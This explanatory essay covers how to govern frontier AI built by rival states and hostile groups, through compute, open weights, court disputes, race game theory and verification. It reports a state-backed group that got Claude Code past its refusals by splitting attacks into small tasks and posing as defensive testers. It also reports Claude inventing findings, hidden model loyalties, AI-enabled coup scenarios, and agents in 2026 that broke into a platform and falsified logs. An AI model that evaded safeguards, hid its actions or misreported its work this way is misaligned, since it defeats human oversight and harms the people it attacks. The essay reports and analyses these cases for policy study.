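# Governing AI built by states and hostile actors

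## Who builds advanced AI, and what would it take to oversee them?

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, at most a few dozen companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Governments know how to oversee companies through licences, inspections and fines. It is much less clear how to oversee a developer that is itself a government, works under a government one does not trust, or is a criminal or terrorist group that will never register with any authority. Whether such a developer counts as hostile depends on who is judging. American officials see Chinese AI as a possible danger, Chinese officials see American AI as one for similar reasons, and neither side trusts the other's account of what happens in its data centres.

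### What it takes to build and run a model

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers feed the model text, code or images, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this a vast number of times. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

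Both jobs run on AI chips, specialised processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The computing power they supply is called compute. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps statistics on AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. A chip running nonstop at a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 16,000 years to do that many, and a hundred thousand such chips would need about two months. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a 150th of the Grok 4 figure. Epoch AI gives no figure for the American models that led the field in early 2026.

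AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that smaller projects can continue without intrusion. Many ideas for oversight start with the hardware because few organisations can run projects that large and few firms make the chips.

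Developers now train a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous amount of mostly public text. In post-training, it learns from narrower data and practice on specific tasks. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Early in 2024, pre-training used 67% of their compute and post-training about 5%. For late 2026, the firm projects 7% and 55%. Some rules apply only above a compute threshold, a set number of FLOP. If these estimates are roughly right, a threshold that counted only pre-training would now miss most of the training.

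Running a finished model costs far less than training one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost anybody can therefore afford to use a frontier model that almost nobody could afford to train, so a great deal depends on who holds the weights.

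A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model and for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names in November 2026. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The benefits include private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and some kinds of safety research. But AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor all use, ban users or withdraw the model. Training a model to decline harmful requests gives only weak protection once the weights are published, because people who have them can often undo the training. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals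 without undoing any training, by asking again.

### A rule, information and a consequence

Oversight of any developer needs a rule, information about what the developer actually does, and a consequence for breaking the rule. Baker and colleagues argue that consequences are needed because competition tempts even well-meaning developers to neglect risks that fall on others, and malicious ones may care little about a rule that nobody enforces. The information has to cover both declared compute, which is the chips and workloads a party has reported, and undeclared compute, which it has left out of its report. An overseer has to check that the report is true, and has to find any undeclared compute before checking it. Verification means checking that a party keeps a rule without relying on its word. Baker and colleagues concede that verification can't make up for a bad rule. Inspectors might prove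 that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, and the model might still be dangerous.

A company under its own country's law is the easiest developer to oversee, because courts and regulators can reach its offices, staff, bank accounts and data centres. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, says that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. But often there is no rule to enforce. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open-source models so far. An American company about to publish the weights of a powerful model therefore falls outside the framework, even though the law could easily reach the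 company.

State laboratories, and private ones that work to a ministry's orders, answer to the same government that would have to punish them. Domestic courts and legislatures have some power over them, but it varies by country and official secrecy reduces it. Suppose a defence ministry requires a safety test before anyone uses a new model, and its own laboratory skips the test to meet a deadline. The minister may know what happened, but the laboratory goes unpunished because the ministry would have to impose the penalty on itself.

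Domestic courts and regulators have no authority over a rival power's laboratories. They can keep the rival's products out of their own market, but this does little about what the rival builds for itself, and a rule binds the rival only if the rival has agreed to it. Even then, it is hard to get information about whether the rival is complying. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) compares checking that a child has brushed its teeth with checking that a nuclear-armed state is keeping a treaty. The parent can more or less see the answer, whereas information about the state may be incomplete, sensitive or deliberately hidden. Harack considers verifying AI to be closer to verifying the treaty.

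Outsiders can learn something from the models a rival releases. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. But the test gave the two governments no information about models that Chinese developers have chosen not to release, just as access to Fable would not show a Chinese tester what Anthropic keeps in-house.

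A group that acts for no government is in principle subject to the police and courts wherever it is, and criminal law already forbids breaking into other people's computers. In practice, the authorities have to identify the group first, and the government there has to be willing to act. In October 2026, researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each, a result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The researchers published what they did, but a criminal group could do the same in secret on its own machines. No provider would have a log of its requests, so the authorities would lack the information they need to identify and punish it.

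One developer can fall under more than one of these headings. Beijing sees DeepSeek as a domestic company, while Washington sees it as part of a rival power's AI effort. The reverse is true of OpenAI. Each government can therefore oversee its own developers more easily than the foreign ones it fears more.

### The leading developers and the gaps between them

The best-known frontier developers in late 2026 are companies. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and a handful of startups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai). Moonshot is another startup. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier leaders and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.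 If that count is right, watching one or two famous Chinese laboratories would not be enough to oversee AI development in China.

The gap between American and Chinese models is different from the gap between closed and open-weight models, though commentators often treat them as the same. They overlap because most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. But OpenAI has published weights too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

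The most careful estimate of the lag between open and closed models comes from Epoch AI, which combines many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the older closed model, rather than statistically close to it. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best work.

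AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro fell short of a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. Overall, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It considers the long test weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns that nobody can infer anything about other abilities from these results.

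Newer figures are mostly at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. In September it found a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka shows shorter lags, mostly between 2 and 6 months, according to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after a closed model with an equal score. But Raschka measures each model on its release day, when the lag is shortest, whereas Epoch AI's four-month average also includes the weeks when closed models move ahead and no new open model has appeared.

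Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, and finds that every model at the frontier in that time was American. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Qian argues that the limited supply of advanced chips and memory holds China back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months.

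Others see the gap closing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This does not by itself contradict a lag of months, since a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in time. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, goes further and says that Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model at launch. British and American testers placed Kimi K3 well below the frontier on cyber tasks, but both findings can be true because hard cyber tasks still separate the best models from the next best, while ordinary commercial work no longer does. When Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, most produced one that worked fully, at a cost of $4.08 with an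 Alibaba model and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The cyber comparison is more relevant to concerns about hostile use.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It does not claim to know how long the next lag will last. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and its results do not show whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. A rule that binds only American developers of closed frontier models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability for about as long as the lag lasts, unless something also restrains the developers who come next.

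## Why does governing AI come down to governing the people and states who control it?

A model that reliably follows instructions serves whoever gives them. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some members of a pilot programme for Anthropic's cybersecurity models reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. The members counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many their owners have fixed. The members were defenders, but an attacker with the same models could have found similar flaws.

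Companies try to stop attackers with safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three in the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's main model. Training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions. Monitoring software looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do. Anthropic can also close a customer's account. These measures work only because Anthropic holds the weights and customers reach the model through its service. Anyone with their own copy of the model can get around them, as with an open-weight model.

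So the safeguards restrain users, and they stay in place only as long as the holder of the weights wants them. If the holder is hostile, the only limits left are those on the holder itself, such as laws it has to obey, chips it cannot buy, staff who refuse to cooperate or rivals who might retaliate. This is true whether the holder trained the model, stole the weights or downloaded them from a public website.

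### A spying campaign on Anthropic's own service

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, but does not set out the evidence for this. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

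The operators built software that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Each job seemed legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and explore the network behind it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

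The activity went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This was too late to prevent the first break-ins. Anthropic also found signs that the operators had handed their access to other teams, which closing a Claude account would not undo. Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing vigilant.

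If the group had held the weights and run the model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine, no accounts to close and no list of targets to warn. The operators could have trained the model not to refuse, so they would not have needed their cover story. A victim might still have noticed a break-in, and police or intelligence agencies might have traced it, but only by working back from the damage. Even in the actual case, all Anthropic could do to the group was cut off its access to Claude. If the attribution is right, the government best placed to arrest the operators is the one that sponsored them.

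Anthropic could watch suspected foreign spies on its commercial service, but it has seen much less of how the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses its models. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the California district court, once Anthropic has supplied a model to the department or one of its contractors, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Monitoring software gives the prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Apart from the model's training, Anthropic's only means of controlling how the department used it was a contract.

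### Accidents, chips and models that refuse their makers

The argument so far assumes that models follow instructions, but current models don't always do so. They can make mistakes or act against their developers' goals, and the danger grows when they work without supervision. A government could cause a disaster this way without wanting to, whether its intentions were good or hostile. It would therefore make sense for enemies to share safety methods, since both sides benefit from preventing such disasters.

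This is a good reason to share safety methods that prevent accidents, but sharing does nothing to prevent intentional harm, and some methods would make such harm easier. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A method that made the model more truthful would have helped the attackers. Methods for keeping a model within its permissions, or for detecting when it has exceeded them, are better candidates for sharing because they mostly prevent accidents that could spread to other countries. Enemies could cooperate on these without agreeing about much else, though each would still have to worry about how the other uses a system that works as intended.

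Controlling chips instead of people would still require a government to enforce the rules on the people who make, sell and own them. The US government can stop an American firm from selling chips to a Chinese laboratory, but no higher authority can stop that firm from selling them to the Pentagon. A developer without enough chips cannot train a frontier model, though chip controls are less effective at limiting the use of a finished one. They are still one of the more useful limits on those who control AI, because they can reduce what a hostile developer is able to do even if it never agrees to them.

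A more direct answer would be to train a model to refuse its own developer. A company could, for example, train its model never to help anyone rig an election, not even the company's chief executive or the head of state. But whoever can order that training can also order its removal, and a hostile government building its own model has no reason to include it.

Such refusals could still matter inside an organisation. A minister who wants the system to do something illegal immediately may not have time to have it retrained, and the engineers who would have to retrain it could object or tell someone. Refusals also constrain customers that use the model as supplied. They can protect a state against some of its own officials, as long as enough other people in the state want to keep that protection.

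### Laws that leave out defence and national security

Two of the main legal texts on AI leave much of that protection to the state itself. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) excludes AI systems that an organisation places on the market, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. Because it requires the purpose to be exclusive, the Act can still apply if a police force uses a military surveillance system for ordinary criminal investigations. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so lawmakers had limited room to go further.

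The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. It also lets a government exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

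The laws of war still apply to military AI, and so do constitutions and parliamentary committees, to the extent that they work in a given country. But a defence ministry that builds a system only for its own military use has no duty under the AI Act to document it, test it or show it to a civilian regulator. Foreign governments, which may have the most to fear from the system, learn nothing about it from these laws.

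### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

In the United States, Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI by contract. Its policy for the defence department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These terms caused little trouble at first, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

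That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out that the US government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a picture of any person's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out mass surveillance. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, but accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence.

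The department held that elected leaders and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Officials feared that Anthropic might hold up an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the company had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its concerns covered only two broad kinds of use. Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the armed forces cannot plan with confidence if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

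On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as defence six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

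Anthropic challenged both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August the California district court struck down the designation made under a law on sabotage by an "adversary". The judge noted that, a day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The court held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

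The federal appeals court in Washington had already declined to suspend the other designation in April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority did not require hostile intent because this second law covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority also thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

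By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited Claude's past refusals. The California court had given such refusals little weight because the public health agency involved was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

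Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the second designation stands. In September, Vincent (2026) reported that the department was close to moving its classified work to other models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the government has not cut all ties with the company. At the start of December, unwire.hk reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service.

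A company can evidently refuse its own government and take it to court, at least in a country with independent courts. But Anthropic could not stop the department from using other suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Neither case settled whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier.

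The appeals ruling also makes it riskier for a company to train refusals into a model it sells to the state. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. People who think elected officials should have the final say may welcome this. But it means the limits on those officials have to come from legislatures, courts and the officials' own subordinates.

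### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could weaken those limits too. They focus on future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be most likely to use such systems to stage a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

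*AI-enabled coups* starts from rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and enough of them can bring a ruler down by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one leader did these jobs, that leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers and civil servants. The earlier argument about control therefore also applies inside a state, because the more reliably the systems obey, the more power goes to whoever gives the orders.

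The loyalty might also be secret. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person's interests, and a government might unknowingly install it in its army or ministries. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, weapons and hacking until they were strong enough to take over, while everybody else had weaker models or none.

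Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems among several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Buying from several providers would make it harder for one company to hide a loyalty in all of a government's systems. But it would also make it easier for the government to drop any provider that refused a request, as the defence department did with Anthropic. Refusals would restrain an abusive government only if several providers refused the same request, or if a law barred all of them from fulfilling it.

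The argument is a forecast about systems more capable than human experts, so nobody can yet test it against a real case. It also assumes that the plotters could rely on their AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could very easily take power for itself. If the reader is right, even a would-be dictator has some reason to be careful.

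Most proposed checks depend on people inside the state who are willing and able to apply them. An independent legislature can demand an audit of the defence ministry's AI, and an engineer who finds a secret loyalty in the system can report it to someone who will act. Where one leader already controls the legislature, the courts and the army, pressure has to come from outside, mainly from other states. The most powerful of these have their own AI projects.

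## Why would rival states accept limits at all?

The states best placed to pressure a rival to limit its AI are building AI themselves, so they would probably have to accept limits too. Each side will agree only if it expects to end up better off than if it kept building without limits, and that depends partly on what the other side does. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that both want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Each country either keeps to a careful pace or races by moving effort away from safety. One of them builds AGI first, and a country racing against a careful rival is more likely to do so. But if either country races, both face the extra danger, which could mean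 an uncontrolled system, new weapons in the wrong hands or a war.

Suppose, for illustration, coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country racing against a careful rival wins three times out of four. If the extra danger lowers each country's payoff by only 1, the average payoffs are as follows, with the first country's given first.

| | Second country restrains | Second country races |
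|---|---|---|
| First country restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| First country races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the second country holds back, the first gets 6 by also holding back and 7 by racing. If the second country races, the first gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. The first country does better by racing in both cases, and the second is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 5 each when they could have had 6.

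Now suppose the extra danger costs each country 4 and nothing else changes.

| | Second country restrains | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| First country restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| First country races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that races while its rival holds back now gets 4, which is less than the 6 it gets if both hold back. But a country that holds back alone gets 0, so it will race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will too.

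### The prize and the danger

In this model, a country gains by racing against a careful rival if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and second, is greater than the harm from the extra danger. Here the extra chance is a quarter and the difference is 8, so racing is better if the harm is less than 2. Governments that see an enormous prize and a modest danger are in a prisoner's dilemma, while those that fear the danger more are in a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way. If only one thinks it is small, that country will race, and the other will then do better by racing too.

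*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, expresses the tipping point as a probability of disaster. It concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and assumes that nobody builds it if both sides pause. A state that builds it alone gains a prize W if it keeps control and suffers a disaster D if it does not. Building it is better than pausing only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if the disaster is nine times as bad as the prize is good, and 50 percent if they are equally large.

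This formula leaves out the harm from losing the race, because a state whose rival has paused cannot lose. That harm does matter in Abraham and colleagues' model, where somebody builds AGI even if both countries are careful. Which model is more realistic depends on the agreement. A complete halt would remove the fear of coming second for as long as it held, whereas the race would continue under safety rules.

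*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence also implies that racing is dangerous. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. But a system that powerful would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished, and whoever controlled the system could dominate politics at home. The paper concludes that well-informed governments are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to hold back as long as the others do. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is, though, and a government that trusted its engineers and doubted that anyone would attack could still choose to race.

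### How a race wears down safety

Countries and companies can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

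A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk. Greater enmity makes winning more important, so teams cut further. Adding teams usually has the same effect, because each team is less likely to win and its own recklessness is therefore less likely to cause a disaster, while a small edge over the others is still worth having.

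If the gap in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams counts for twice as much in the race as giving up all safety, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following results for two teams with full enmity. There is no chance of disaster if neither team knows its own ability or the other's. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own ability, and 42 percent if both teams know both abilities. In that last case, halving the enmity lowers the chance to 23 percent, while having five teams instead of two, still with full enmity, raises it to 67 percent.

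Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. A team that knows neither its own ability nor its rivals' has no such reason to cut corners. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than ability, complete openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own ability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

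If more knowledge generally raised the risk, inspections could be harmful even when both sides kept the rules, since inspectors learn how far along each side is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a more reassuring result with a model in which a lead only improves the odds of winning, whereas in the 2013 model the highest score always wins. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead nearly decides the race. Otherwise it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Ignorance of a rival's progress also did damage in the race for the atomic bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany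 would fail to build one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a disaster many times worse than losing to a hated rival, which was the worst outcome in the 2013 model. In the 2026 model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts. The main results assume that the states are equally capable, that the winner takes all, and that there is little doubt someone can build superintelligence. Both states then race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state copies the other. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a race that might lead nowhere is less attractive.

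A state that is far ahead may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, though a laggard need not race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Abraham and colleagues also ran their model over many rounds. Any round might produce AGI, and until one does, countries earn income from ordinary AI. If they earn more when both are careful than when both race, and AGI still seems far off, each can keep the other careful by threatening to race permanently after any violation. The threat works less well as AGI gets closer, because the final prize starts to outweigh the income. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach while AGI seems distant, though governments are also less likely to see a need for one then.

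Real people don't always follow such calculations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race where unsafe development paid more at once and moved them ahead faster, but exposed them to a possible loss. The researchers had predicted that the size of the risk and each player's general attitude to risk would affect how often people chose the unsafe option, but they found no significant effect of either. They suggest that players responded to their own early choices, their opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind. Players in an experiment are not governments, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a convincing report on the dangers would be enough to slow a race.

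### When does cheating stop paying?

The discussion so far has left out the chance that a cheat is caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives unsafe developers some chance of being found out and losing their benefit. The same idea can apply to a state that breaks an agreement.

Let G be what the state gains if nobody detects the violation, and L what it loses, compared with keeping the agreement, if others detect it in time to act. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is below zero, and cheating fails to pay, when

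p > G/(G + L).

The required chance of timely detection varies widely with G and L. For example, if G is 10 and L is 40, it has to exceed 10/50, or 0.2, so even fairly weak monitoring would be enough. If G is 90 and L is 10, it has to exceed 0.9, so inspectors could rarely miss a hidden data centre or act too slowly.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats undetected gets 7 instead of 6. If the other side finds out early and returns to racing, both get 5. G and L are then both 1, so the chance of detection has to exceed 0.5 to deter cheating, unless there is some further penalty. In the stag hunt, secret racing brings only 4, so a state that expects the other to comply has no reason to cheat. Monitoring is still useful there because it gives each state reason to expect the other to comply. However, inspectors who look closely enough to confirm compliance may also see secrets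 that a rival could exploit.

Detection and response together must take less than the breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation to the point where it gives a decisive advantage. Suppose breakout takes twelve months, inspectors need five to find and confirm a secret project, and governments need four to agree on a response and carry it out. That leaves three months to spare. If better training methods cut breakout to eight months, the response would be completed a month too late. A state that already had a decisive advantage might also be able to ignore the penalty, which would make L close to zero.

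Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up. If they are right, a state could break out very quickly once that growth began. An agreement would then have to forbid an earlier step that is easier to see, such as assembling the chips for a very large training run.

### The agent incidents of 2026

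In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the break-in happened during a safety exercise and that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

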